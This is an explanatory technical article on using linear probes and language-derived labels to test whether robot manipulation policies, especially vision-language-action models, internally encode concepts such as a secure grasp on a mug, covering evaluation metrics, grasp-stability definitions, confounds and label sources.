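# Probing Robot Manipulation Policies for Task Concepts with Language-Labelled Actions

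## What a concept check on a robot policy is

A manipulation policy is the program that moves a robot arm. Its inputs are camera images, readings from the robot's joints and often an instruction such as "pick up the mug", and its outputs are movements of the arm and gripper. In many current robots, the policy is a neural network trained on recorded demonstrations, often made while a person steered the robot by remote control. A very common design is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network first trained on images and text from the internet and then trained further to produce robot actions. Google introduced the term in July 2023 with its RT-2 model, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The newsletter Construction Physics lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that now use the design.

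A concept check tests whether the numbers inside a robot policy's neural network encode some fact about the task that a person can state and verify, such as "the mug is held securely". An engineer collects moments when the fact holds and moments when it does not, records what the network computes at each one, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. One source of labels for these moments is a description of the robot's behaviour in ordinary language, such as "the gripper closes on the handle and lifts". Researchers have tested each part of this procedure on real policies, but apparently nobody has yet run all of it in one study.

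### Why look inside at all

The alternative to a concept check is to run the robot many times and count its successes. That count is necessary, but it does not show why the robot succeeded. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four policies that completed at least 98% of the tasks in LIBERO-Object, a simulated benchmark in which the arm has to pick out one object among six. When they replaced each instruction with an unrelated random sentence, one of the policies, FastWAM, still completed the original task in 87.0% of trials, and another, Physical Intelligence's widely used π0.5, did so in 64.9%. This is probably because many robot datasets pair each scene with one target, so a policy can infer the target from the scene alone.

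Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, use the term shortcut learning for this kind of reliance on features unrelated to the task. They trace it to little variety within each of the smaller datasets that make up a large training dataset, and to large differences between those smaller datasets. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) says that under such conditions, the identity of the task gets entangled with particular scenes, robots and camera positions.

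A policy that relies on a shortcut can pass any number of trials in the familiar setting, because the correlation it depends on holds there. It fails when the robot is moved to another kitchen where the correlation no longer holds. *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark, evaluated four general-purpose policies, and all four scored lower under randomized conditions outside the familiar range. This drop is consistent with reliance on shortcuts, but unfamiliar conditions may simply be harder, and success rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

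The problem may be shrinking. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, say that a model will often ignore language in scenes where its training data always show the same behaviour. They tested their own newer model on instructions that contradicted those habits, such as putting the trash in the bin for dishes and the dishes in the trash, and they report large gains over its predecessors. But a buyer cannot tell from an average gain whether a particular policy still relies on the scene in a particular task.

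### One time step through the network

The open-source model described in *OpenVLA* (2024) is no longer new, but it is simple enough to follow from end to end. At each time step it takes one instruction and one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels. An image encoder divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A small network called the projector then converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. Each patch is now a token, one item in the sequence that the language model processes. The words of the instruction also become tokens, but *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) puts image tokens at roughly ten times the number of instruction tokens.

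The whole sequence goes through the backbone, the vision-language part of the model. In OpenVLA, the backbone is built around the 32-layer language model Llama 2. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position and mixes in information from other positions, so the vector at the word "mug" can depend on what the camera shows. These vectors are the activations. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, count 33 sets of them in OpenVLA, one before the first layer and one after each layer, with 4,096 numbers in every vector. The image positions alone account for almost 35 million numbers per time step. Anyone examining the policy therefore has to choose a layer and either a position or a way of averaging over positions.

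The model outputs an action of seven numbers, which specify a small change in the gripper's position and orientation and how far it should open. The designers divided the range of each number into 256 bins, and the model picks one bin per number the way a language model picks the next word. The arm then moves a little and the camera takes a new picture. This cycle repeats about six times a second on a single graphics card.

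Six actions a second produce jerky motion, and many later models divide the work between two parts. The model in *π0* (2024) has a vision-language backbone and a second, smaller set of weights, the action expert, which computes the movement. Ai and colleagues describe π0.7 as having a backbone with 4 billion parameters and an action expert with 860 million. The action expert works on 50 action tokens, one for each of the next 50 movements. These tokens draw on the backbone's activations, and the action expert refines random noise into a finished sequence in five rounds. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 movements before it switches to a newly computed sequence.

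A concept check can probe the backbone or the action expert, and the two may contain different facts. In MolmoBot, a VLA model that *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines in detail, the backbone gets only images and the instruction, while the action expert also gets the readings from the robot's joints. A fact that is hard to see in the images, such as how far the fingers have closed behind a mug, might therefore be in the action expert but missing from the backbone. In π0.7, however, the backbone gets the joint readings too.

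### The mug example

In an invented example, which the later steps of the procedure also use, a policy makes 200 recorded attempts to lift a mug. It holds the mug in 150 attempts and misses or drops it in 50. A frame is one time step with its image and activations. Each attempt lasts about 100 frames, so the recording has about 20,000. The concept is "the mug is held securely".

The testers deliberately raised the share of failures. A policy that failed once in 50 attempts would produce only about four failures in 200 attempts, too few to train and test a classifier. As a result, the 25% failure rate in this recording does not indicate how often the policy would fail in ordinary use.

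An attempt succeeds or fails as a whole, but the concept can change from one frame to the next. In a successful attempt, the gripper is not yet holding the mug as it approaches, and in an attempt that ends with a drop, the gripper may have had a decent hold for a while.

### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that takes an activation from the policy and predicts the concept. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method of training a classifier to predict a property from a model's internal representations. The policy's own weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. The simplest and most common probe computes p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the activation, w is a learned list of weights of the same length, b is a single learned number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A value of p near 1 means the probe predicts a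 secure hold.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to study what each layer of a network contributes. Robotics researchers now apply them to VLA models, and *Progress Probes P²* (2026) fits them to π0.5 to monitor the robot while it runs.

The most familiar score for a probe is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Accuracy misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the engineer tests a probe on eight attempts it was not trained on, taking one frame near the end of each. The robot holds the mug in six of them, the same proportion as in the full recording. The probe gives those six scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and gives the two failures 0.60 and 0.30. If scores above 0.5 count as "held", the probe is right on five of the six holds and one of the two failures,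 an accuracy of 75%. A rule that ignored the robot and always answered "held" would also get 75%.

Yet these scores do contain information, because the holds mostly rank above the failures. AUROC measures exactly this: it is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The eight attempts give twelve pairs of one hold and one failure. The five highest-scoring holds beat both failures, which makes ten pairs, and the hold at 0.40 beats only the failure at 0.30, which makes eleven. The AUROC is 11/12, about 0.92. The rule that always answers "held" gives every case the same score, and since ties count as half it gets 0.5, which is chance level. (With only two failures an AUROC of 0.92 is very uncertain, of course. Eight cases are enough for showing the arithmetic and for little else.)

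The study by Lu and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. They trained linear probes on OpenVLA to predict 0/1 labels computed from the simulator. One label was whether the gripper had grasped a particular bowl, which is about as close as published work comes to the mug example. Accuracy exceeded 0.90 in most layers. But they kept any label that was true in between 1% and 99% of the training frames and did not balance the classes, so for the most lopsided labels, always giving the same answer could have scored close to 0.99. They also caution that the objects and goals varied too little, which made the task easy. And they used only successful episodes, so the probe for "grasped" had few chances to distinguish a firm hold from one about to fail, which is the distinction the mug example requires.

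### Decodable, used, reliable

An engineer who reports that a policy "represents" a secure grasp could mean several things, each requiring different evidence. The weakest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations on episodes outside the probe's training set. A stronger claim is that the policy uses the concept, so that changing its internal representation of the concept changes the robot's actions accordingly. For example, if somebody shifted the activations from "held" to "not held", the policy should stop lifting and grasp again. Customers care about a third claim, that the policy acts reliably where the concept matters. It should lift when the hold is secure and grasp again when it is not, with the mugs, lighting and interruptions it will encounter in use.

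A probe can decode a concept from a policy's activations even when the policy doesn't use that concept to act. In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. The four policies still moved towards the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of LIBERO-Object trials, and towards the new one in at most 13.0%. Yet in both policies that the team probed, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a linear probe recovered the newly named object almost perfectly. The object was easy to decode because the team took the activations at the positions of the instruction's words, which include the object's name. The policies did respond to language in general, since a random sentence lowered their success, but they failed to link the named object to the choice of what to grasp.

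Whether a policy uses the information it encodes can also depend on circumstances. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied Octo-Small, a policy that receives the previous camera frame along with the current one. Their probes could partly decode the previous frame at every depth past the input. But when they swapped in the corresponding activations from another episode, they found that the policy relied measurably more on the past only if they had blacked out the current frame entirely. This seems to be because almost everything the probes could decode about the past was already in the current frame. Testing the same policy under normal conditions and with a blocked camera could therefore give different results.

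Finally, a policy that uses a concept can still behave badly if its value for that concept is wrong. MolmoBot's action expert has an internal value for the wrist angle. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* overwrote that value throughout a run, and the wrist turned the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the angle written in. This shows that the policy uses the value. The opposite turn makes sense if the value serves as an estimate of where the wrist is, since an estimate that is 20 degrees too high calls for a correction of about 20 degrees back.

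An event as ordinary as a pause can cause an error similar to the one that false angles produced. In the same study, the researchers froze MolmoBot's arm for several actions while it was still reaching for the object. The task phase decoded by their probe shifted from "reach" towards "grasp", and the share of steps that commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the arm stands still whenever the gripper operates in the demonstrations, so the policy has learned to treat stillness as a cue. Because they stopped the arm and did not edit the activations, the experiment shows that the decoded phase and the gripper command go wrong together, but not that one drives the other. A mug-lifting policy with this fault could close its gripper on air every time a safety stop held up the arm, and the 200 recorded attempts would not reveal the fault unless at least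 one included a pause.

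## Defining grasp stability so that it can be tested

Training a probe for "the mug is held securely" requires a yes-or-no label for every training frame, so someone has to define a secure hold. In practice, people use "stable grasp" for at least four conditions. The loosest is that the policy has commanded the gripper to close, which is easy to read from the log. The second is that the fingers touch the mug, and the third is that the mug rises with the hand. The most demanding is that the mug stays in place in the hand when pushed or shaken.

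A robot can meet one of these conditions and fail the next. A gripper that closes on air has followed its command without touching anything. A fingertip that nudges the mug across the table is touching it but not holding it. A finger hooked loosely through the handle can lift the mug, but the mug may swing off when the arm speeds up.

Published definitions vary too. In the MolmoBot experiments, *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* counts a frame as contact if any part of the gripper touches the object with nonzero force. To identify when a grasp becomes stable, it requires contact at three consecutive queries of the policy and, if the object rose at all, a lift of at least 2 cm. Roa and Suárez (2014), in their review *Grasp quality measures*, use a stricter definition, in which any error that a disturbance causes in the object's position must disappear after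 the disturbance ends. If a mug slips 1 cm under a push and stays there, the grasp is unstable by that definition but would pass a test that tolerates 2 cm of movement.

### Force closure and the Ferrari-Canny measure

Roboticists can also calculate the quality of a grasp from the points where the fingers touch the object. The calculation starts with friction. In the usual model, a fingertip can push sideways along a surface with at most μ times its pressing force, where μ is the friction coefficient. The forces it can exert without slipping therefore form a cone around the line perpendicular to the surface, with a half-angle of arctan μ (about 22 degrees for μ = 0.4).

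A grasp has force closure if the fingers can counter a push or twist from any direction, up to some magnitude, with forces inside their friction cones. For two fingers, *A self-supervised learning-based 6-DOF grasp planning method for manipulator* (2021) uses a quick test that checks whether the line between the two contact points lies inside both cones. Fingertips on opposite faces of a mug's handle pass. On a steeply tapered mug, where that line might run 30 degrees off the perpendicular, they fail at μ = 0.4 and pass at μ = 0.6. However, the test ignores rotation about the line between the contacts, which two hard fingertips that each touch at a single point can't prevent. Soft fingertips touch over a patch and can resist that twist, so whether a grasp has force closure also depends on how one models the contact.

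The general version combines forces with torques. A finger that exerts a force F at a point p, measured from the mug's centre of mass, also produces a torque τ = p × F. The pair ω = (F, τ/ρ) is called a wrench. It has six numbers, and ρ is a length that puts torques on the same scale as forces. Let W be the set of all wrenches that the fingers can produce together when their pressing forces add up to at most 1. The grasp has force closure if the zero wrench lies strictly inside W. The Ferrari-Canny measure, which goes back to a 1992 paper by Ferrari and Canny, is

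ε = the minimum of ‖ω‖ over all ω on the boundary of W.

*graspit-py* (2026), a grasp-planning tool, computes ε as the radius of the largest ball centered at zero that fits inside W. This is the size of the smallest disturbance that can break the grasp, per unit of squeezing force.

Suppose the gripper presses on two opposite sides of the mug with 10 newtons each. Ignoring torques, friction can carry at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 newtons when μ = 0.4. Breaking the grasp along the squeezing direction takes more force, so the smallest disturbance that breaks it is 8 newtons. A 350-gram mug weighs about 3.4 newtons, so it stays up. If the mug is wet and μ falls to 0.15, friction can carry only 3 newtons and the mug slides out. Force closure holds in both cases because it requires only that ε be greater than zero.

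Checking force closure requires the contact points, the surface normal at each of them, and the friction coefficient. The Ferrari-Canny measure also requires a limit on the finger forces, the centre of mass and a choice of ρ. A simulator can supply all of this, although its friction coefficient is a chosen setting. On a real robot, contact geometry and forces are hard to obtain reliably, as *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026) points out. *FIRMGrasp* (2026) shows that the set W for a lower friction coefficient fits inside the set for a higher one. A tester can therefore use the lowest plausible coefficient, and a grasp that has force closure at that value will also have it at every higher value.

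Roa and Suárez also cite comparisons in which grasps with high Ferrari-Canny scores did not necessarily succeed in the real world. One reason is that the object often ends up in a different position in the hand than the planner assumed. This matters less for labelling recorded frames than for planning, since a simulator has the contacts that actually occurred, but the doubt about friction remains.

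### Lifting, shaking and pushing

A physical test needs no model of the contacts. The robot lifts the object and holds it for a fixed time or shakes it, or somebody pushes on the object. The settings determine how demanding such a test is. *EquiDexFlow* (2026) includes a simulated shake test, adapted from earlier work, that switches gravity off and pushes the object along six directions. A grasp passes if the object drifts less than 2 cm in each. The push equals the object's mass times 0.5 m/s², about a twentieth of its weight, and the friction coefficient is 10, far higher than for ordinary fingertips. A grasp could pass this test and still be unable to hold up a mug, so *EquiDexFlow* adds a separate lift test with gravity on and a sideways disturbance.

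A workable definition, invented for the mug example, uses a push test. The arm is frozen at a given frame, with gravity on and the gripper's current command unchanged, and the mug is pushed in each of six directions with a force of half its weight. The mug is held securely at that frame if, in every direction, no finger contact breaks and the mug moves less than 2 cm relative to the gripper. The downward push raises the load from 3.4 to about 5.1 newtons, which the grip on the dry mug above can hold. With μ = 0.2, the same grip could hold 4 newtons, so it could lift the mug but would fail the test.

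### Actions, states and outcomes

This definition describes a state of the hand and the mug, whereas a sentence like "the gripper grasps the mug" describes an action. Someone watching a video could write that sentence as the fingers close, and it would be true even if the mug dropped a second later. Labels computed from a simulator can have the same problem. In the MolmoBot study, the "grasp" phase starts shortly before the first command to close the gripper and lasts until the held object has risen 3 mm, and it includes failed grasps and retries. Even if a probe decoded that phase perfectly, an engineer could not use the result to determine whether the hold is secure.

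Stability is also awkward to label because it shows partly in what happens later. A tester can label the present state ("both fingers are touching the mug now") or the future outcome ("the mug is still in the hand two seconds from now"). *The Feeling of Success* (Calandra, Owens and colleagues, 2017) used outcome labels. In 9,269 trials, a robot closed its gripper on 106 different objects with randomly varied force. Each label recorded whether the object was still in the gripper two seconds after the lift, and neural networks had to predict it from sensor readings taken before the lift.

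A probe that predicts a state label shows that the present contact or hold is decodable, whereas a probe that predicts an outcome label shows only that the activations contain some information that predicts success. For example, if the robot usually drops the blue mug, the mug's colour predicts the outcome before the gripper has moved. The outcome label also depends on what the policy plans to do. When the robot sets the mug down on purpose, a secure hold is labelled "not in the hand two seconds later". A loose hold can also get a good label if nothing disturbs it.

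In a simulator, a tester can avoid most of this by saving the full state at a frame, running the push test from there and then restoring the state. The label still depends on what happens after the frame, but every frame now gets the same standard disturbance, whatever the policy was about to do. This takes a lot of computation, since six pushes at each of the 20,000 frames in the mug recording would require 120,000 short simulations, or 12,000 if the tester uses every tenth frame. On a real robot, a push changes the rest of the attempt, so 200 attempts would give roughly 200 clean labels.

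### What the policy can observe

A policy cannot represent a difference that is absent from its inputs. Suppose two frames show the same mug at the same height with the fingers in the same position, but in one of them the gripper is squeezing half as hard. If the policy has only cameras and joint readings, its inputs are the same for both frames, and so are its activations, apart from the random noise in an action expert. Any probe will therefore give both frames the same score. Such a policy can represent only the visible and kinematic correlates of stability, such as where the fingers sit on the mug, whether they stopped before closing fully, and whether the mug has begun to slip. Detecting slip also requires more than one image. OpenVLA gets only the current image, while MolmoBot also gets one from eight steps earlier.

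This limit affects most current policies. According to *Visible Touch* (Dogan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), most modern policies, including VLA models, use only vision and joint readings, and contact tends to be hidden from the cameras when it matters most. *Integrating High-Resolution Tactile Sensing into Grasp Stability Prediction* (2022) likewise reports that a gripper blocking the view of the object was a common cause of wrong predictions.

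Cameras reveal contact fairly well. A linear probe on MolmoBot's backbone, which gets no joint readings, decoded contact with 91.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 65% accuracy for always giving the more common answer. The outcome of a grasp seems harder to see. On objects absent from the training data, Calandra and colleagues predicted it with 68.8% accuracy from an ordinary camera, 75.6% from touch sensors in the fingertips and 77.8% from both. Chance was 61.8%. These figures come from small 2017 networks and one camera position. A depth camera alone reached 73.2%, so better visual input might make up much of the difference.

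The hardware can also make force visible. *VISTA* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a depth camera to track how far a gripper's soft fingers bend. A probe for secure holds is more likely to work on a policy with such a gripper than on one with rigid fingers, even if neither robot has a force sensor.

The gripper's motor also provides information about the grasp, because it draws more current when the fingers meet resistance. *MIM-VLA* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2026) adds this signal to SmolVLA, a small VLA model. A recurrent network compresses the motor's recent current, position and velocity into one token of 128 numbers. The team first trained this network on 360 recordings of the gripper handling 18 objects, with human-reviewed labels for contact and for five phases (idle, closing, squeezing, holding and opening). Only the part of the policy that commands the gripper receives the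 token.

In the main experiments, the robot squeezed two objects in turn and had to pick the one that resisted more. MIM-VLA succeeded in 75.0% of trials (195 of 260, across 13 pairs of objects), compared with 48.8% for the SmolVLA baseline. A version that received the raw motor current succeeded in 29.2%. On three pairs that were not in the training data, MIM-VLA scored 58.3% and the baseline 35.0%.

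Random guessing would pick the right object half the time, so the lowest of these scores probably include trials that failed for other reasons, such as a bad squeeze or pick-up. When the researchers tested the comparison step by itself on completed recordings, it was right 99.5% of the time. MIM-VLA also has a separate module that stores and compares the two squeezes, so the gap of 26 percentage points does not measure the value of the motor signal alone.

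Resistance is different from security, since a hard, wet mug resists strongly but slips easily. Lee and colleagues say that their yes-or-no contact label cannot distinguish an early fingertip touch from a grasp that bears a load. They expect the 128 numbers in the token to preserve that difference, but they report no probe for it. Their raw egg test comes closer to measuring stability, because the robot had to pick the egg up, hold it for ten seconds and release it unbroken. MIM-VLA succeeded in 6 of 20 trials and the baseline in 1.

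A policy may not benefit from an added sensor. Dogan and colleagues gave a policy simulated contact forces in two ways. Drawing the forces as arrows on the camera images raised the success rate by 15.7 percentage points on average, while appending them to the joint readings lowered it by 5.7 points. (The appended version summarized the forces more compactly, so the comparison is not exact.) A tester should therefore list what the policy receives before choosing a definition of grasp stability, and treat the list as an upper limit on what a probe can find.

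### Confounds in the mug example

A confound is another quantity that varies with the concept and could account for the probe's score. A secure hold on a mug has at least four: how far the gripper has closed, the phase of the task, the time elapsed, and whether the mug is off the table. Chen and colleagues addressed the first by measuring how the fingers bend relative to their rigid base, to remove spurious correlations between the gripper's position and contact.

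A classifier can score well using elapsed time alone. Suppose each attempt lasts 100 frames. In the 150 successful attempts, the secure hold begins at frame 40 and lasts to the end, and the 50 failures never reach one. A rule that labels every frame after frame 40 "held" is correct on all frames of the successes and the first 40 frames of each failure. It therefore gets 17,000 of 20,000 frames right, or 85%, without any information about the mug. Labelling every frame "not held" would score 55%.

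To separate a concept from its confounds, the recording has to contain cases where one is present without the other. The easiest case to produce is a closed but empty gripper, which happens when someone takes the mug away before the robot makes its usual movement. The table lists such cases for each candidate definition, and tests later in the procedure use them.

| Definition | Test | Main confounds | Cases that separate them |
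|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper has a command to close | Read the command log | Gripper opening, task phase, elapsed time | A close command early in the approach; fingers that an obstacle keeps open despite the command |
| Both fingers touch the mug | Contact forces in the simulator, or touch sensors | Gripper opening, task phase, elapsed time | A closed but empty gripper; a mug pushed against open fingers |
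| The mug rises with the hand | The mug is at least 2 cm above its support and moves with the hand | Object height, task phase, elapsed time | A mug standing on a high shelf; a firm hold before the lift begins |
| The grasp has force closure, with ε above a chosen margin | Calculate from contact points, surface directions and friction | Gripper opening, the part of the mug between the fingers | The same finger positions on a dry mug and a wet one |
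| The mug stays put under a push | Six pushes at half its weight, with gravity on; contact persists and movement stays under 2 cm | Gripper opening, task phase, elapsed time, object height | A closed but empty gripper; firm and loose holds at the same opening, height and frame number |
| The mug is still in the hand two seconds later | Look ahead in the recording | All four of the above, the kind of mug, a planned release | A firm hold that the robot releases on purpose; a loose hold that nothing disturbs |

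## Obtaining language labels for robot actions

The push test gives a trustworthy label, but running it on thousands of frames is practical only in a simulator. Ordinary-language descriptions of the robot's behaviour are much easier to get, and many datasets already include some. They come from the robot's instructions, people who watch the recording, programs that turn the robot's motion into phrases, or vision-language models that caption the video. Not all of these descriptions cover what happened to the mug.

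### The task instruction

Datasets for VLA models usually pair each attempt with an instruction, which can serve as a label without further annotation. But an instruction describes what somebody wanted the robot to do, which may differ from what it did. When Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object, they trained their probe to predict the object in the new instruction. This label was correct for the instruction but would usually have been wrong for what the robot was reaching for, because the policies mostly kept moving towards the old target.

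An instruction describes a whole attempt rather than each action within it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) treats concepts such as PUT, OPEN and PUSH in π0.5 as properties of entire tasks. For each concept, a single learned feature separated the tasks that involve it from the others with 100% accuracy. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and a feature that responds to the sight of a drawer might separate the "open" tasks just as well.

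The instruction is nearly useless as a label for a secure grasp, because all 200 attempts in the mug recording, including the 50 failures, have the same instruction, "pick up the mug". Collections of robot language may also leave out failures. *The Human--VLA Communication Gap* (2026), for example, draws its corpus from annotations of successful demonstrations in DROID, a large dataset of real-robot recordings.

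### Descriptions by people

A person who watches a recording can describe what actually happened, including that the mug wobbled or slipped. Corey Lynch and Pierre Sermanet used such crowd-sourced descriptions to train policies. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) built on that work with a cheaper, automatic labelling method. Three people steered a simulated robot for 24 hours without any set task, which produced about 2.4 million time steps. Separately, the team collected more than 400 crowd-sourced sentences for 34 tasks, such as "lift the red block from the table". A program then compared the simulator's state at the start and end of a stretch of play, identified the task the robot had completed, and attached a matching sentence.

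People wrote the sentences in CALVIN, but a program assigned them to stretches of robot data in which a task was completed. A firm lift and a shaky one can therefore get the same sentence, and a failed grasp gets none, so the sentences are poor labels for grasp quality. The team also limited the language to 1% of the data, to imitate a realistic shortage of annotation. Researchers still use the benchmark, including for *PointMapPolicy* (2025).

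Some datasets divide behaviour more finely. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the Language-Table dataset with 399,846 short captions for 23,019 episodes, or about 17 per episode. A segment ends when the caption changes. These segments are short enough to separate an approach from a push, but perhaps not to identify the moment when a closing gripper starts to hold an object.

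Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *RT-H* that human annotators often misplaced the transition between two skills and misjudged the direction of motion because of the camera angle. A viewer who has only the video also can't see how hard the gripper squeezes, so if a wet mug and a dry one look alike, the viewer will describe both holds as firm.

### Phrases generated from motion

Belkhale and colleagues wrote a program to produce the labels for RT-H, a policy that first predicts a phrase such as "move arm forward" and then computes the movement. The program takes nine numbers that describe the robot's motion at each time step: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation, two for the base and one for the gripper. It drops the numbers below a threshold and turns the rest into words, with the largest movement first, as in "move arm forward and close gripper". The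 combinations give more than 2,500 phrases without manual annotation.

*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a longer stretch of movement. A program takes the hand's net movement over a chunk of actions and fills in a template to produce phrases such as "move right 5 cm", with distances in whole centimetres. Half of the phrases give directions relative to the robot's base and half relative to the gripper. A tester who pools these labels must keep track of which kind each one is, because "left" can mean different things when the gripper is turned. The phrase at a given frame describes the movement that follows, so a probe trained on these phrases predicts what the robot is about to do.

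Templates can mention objects if the program knows where they are. *LACY* (Hong, Yu et al., 2025) describes pick-and-place actions with sentences such as "Pick the yellow block and place it in the middle left of the workspace." When the destination is close to another object, the program describes it relative to that object. The action consists only of a pick position and a place position, so the sentence does not describe how the gripper holds the block.

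No published study appears to have trained a probe on free-text descriptions of a robot's actions. Published probes mostly use labels from fixed rules or from a simulator, such as those produced by the detector functions of Lu and colleagues. The closest experiment, in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used six words: up, down, left, right, forward and backward. A program averages the hand's movement over a chunk of demonstrated actions, discards chunks in which the hand barely moves, and names the direction of the largest component. For example, it labels an average movement of 4 units up, 2 forward and 1 left as "up".

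The team compared four versions of a small VLA model. For each version, they trained a linear classifier on the last-layer activation just before the action tokens, using 8,000 samples from LIBERO-Spatial, one of the benchmark's task sets. They then tested the classifier on 1,500 samples from the same set and 1,500 from LIBERO-Object, which has different tasks.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on LIBERO-Spatial | Accuracy on LIBERO-Object |
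|---|---|---|
| Backbone left as it was before robot training | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| Ordinary training on demonstrations | 86.0% | 21.4% |
| Training that keeps the backbone close to its original state | 70.7% | 28.5% |
| The same, plus training to predict the direction words | 94.4% | 30.3% |

Picking one of six words at random would score 16.7%, and always picking the most common direction could score more. All four probes therefore lost most of their advantage over guessing when the tasks changed. The 86.0% for ordinary training is better evidence than the 94.4% of what a policy learns without being taught the words, because the team had trained the model that scored 94.4% to predict the same kind of label.

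The choice of words made no difference to these probes. A classifier treats its classes as numbered categories, so it would score the same if "forward" were called "purple". Language is useful for a yes-or-no probe because of the distinctions people draw with it. The words did matter when Dalal and colleagues trained the policy. On a test with swapped object positions, the version trained on direction words succeeded in 22.6% of trials. When the team substituted unrelated words, such as "purple" for "forward" and "tree" for "up", success fell to nearly zero, about the same as with ordinary training.

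Motion phrases do not show whether the gripper is holding the mug securely, because the program computes them only from the movement of the hand and gripper. If the gripper closes on air and the arm rises, the phrases are "close gripper" and "move arm up", just as in a successful lift. A firm hold and a loose one also get identical phrases if the hand follows the same path. Belkhale and colleagues note that phrases about objects, such as "grasp the object handle", would probably require human annotation or reliable object tracking.

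Motion phrases are also problematic as evidence of understanding because a policy has to compute its next movement to act. It is therefore unsurprising if a probe can decode "move up" from the policy's activations. The phrases are still useful for finding when the gripper closed or the arm began to rise, and for labelling confounds such as task phase.

### Captions from a vision-language model

A vision-language model can describe objects as well as motion, at very low cost. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, used one to caption existing demonstrations, including a million clips from the data behind MolmoBot. For each segment, they gave the model up to ten evenly spaced frames, the task description, a list of objects and the labels of neighbouring segments. In separate calls, they prompted it to describe the motion, the scene, the arm's pose and the purpose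 of the segment. The pose prompt is the most relevant to grasping because the model has to report the gripper's state at the start, middle and end of the clip.

Kim and colleagues report that one call costs about $0.0011. Captioning each of the 200 mug attempts in all four ways would take 800 calls and cost about $0.90. A separate call for each of the 20,000 frames would cost only about $22.

The captions are easy to obtain but not always reliable. Ten frames spread over a 100-frame attempt are 11 frames apart, so a slip that lasts five frames may fall between them. The task description can also lead the model to report a grasp that the images don't show. The motion prompt tells the model not to "hallucinate or make up the action", but it may still do so. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their captions inherit the biases of a single model. Average success in their simulated tests rose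 from 44% to 49% when a small model trained on the captions supplied extra instructions to the policy. This suggests that the captions contain useful information, but it doesn't show that they describe the grip correctly.

Newer captions include more interpretation. An anonymous project called *ARC* automatically labelled 1.2 million frames from about 75,000 DROID demonstrations, or about 16 per demonstration. Each annotation has fields for the current state, the cause, a possible consequence, the intended effect, the next action, what to avoid and whether the task is complete. A tester might use the "state" field as a label, but the "effect" field describes what the action should accomplish, so it has the same weakness as an instruction.

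Testers also need to know whether the policy received the captions. Kim and colleagues add them to the policy's prompt, and *ARC* trains policies to act on its annotations. If the prompt contains "the gripper is holding the mug", a probe can decode the grasp from those words even if the policy has extracted nothing about it from the images. Testers should therefore keep the labels out of the prompt while recording activations.

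Labels obtained by asking the policy to describe its own behaviour can be unreliable. Dalal and colleagues asked the language part of several VLA models which way the arm would move next, and compared the answers with the movements the models produced. The answers matched the movements in 16.8% of cases for the model with ordinary training, about as often as random answers would, and in 78.4% for the version trained on direction words.

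| Source | What it describes | Time covered | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | What the robot should do | The whole attempt | None, if the dataset has it | The robot did something else or failed |
| People who watch the recording | What appeared to happen | A chosen segment | High, since someone must watch | Misplaced transitions, inconsistent wording, invisible forces |
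| Sentences attached by a program, as in CALVIN | Which task the robot completed | A stretch containing one task | Low, but needs simulator states | No detail about quality; failures have no description |
| Phrases generated from motion | How the hand and gripper moved | One time step or one chunk | Almost none | Mixed-up directions, small movements lost, no information about the grip |
| Captions from a vision-language model | What the images seem to show | A segment, from a few frames | About a tenth of a cent per call | Invented actions, missed brief events |

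### From a sentence to a label

To turn captions into probe targets, the tester fixes the wording of the concept, decides what each caption implies about it, and then assigns the result to frames.

The wording should match the reference test, so "held securely" means that the mug would pass the push test. The tester should also write down in advance which expressions count as evidence of a secure hold. For example, "firmly" might count and "picks up" might not. Without such rules, two people will convert the same caption into different labels.

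Each caption then gets a value of true, false or not stated for the concept. "The mug slips out of the gripper" makes "held securely" false from the slip onwards. "The gripper closes on the mug" gets "not stated", because the hold that follows could be firm or loose. Treating every caption that doesn't mention a secure hold as a negative example would mislabel many secure holds as false, because people seldom comment on the grip when they describe an ordinary lift.

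The simplest way to assign the three values is a keyword rule, such as marking the concept true whenever "firmly" or "securely" appears. Such rules need little compute and are easy to inspect. They fail on negation ("does not grip the mug firmly"), on synonyms ("has a good grip on the mug") and on words that apply to something else ("presses firmly on the lid"). Wulff and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they scored generated captions by word overlap. Captions scored lower for using "move" where the original had "place", although the two meant much the same thing.

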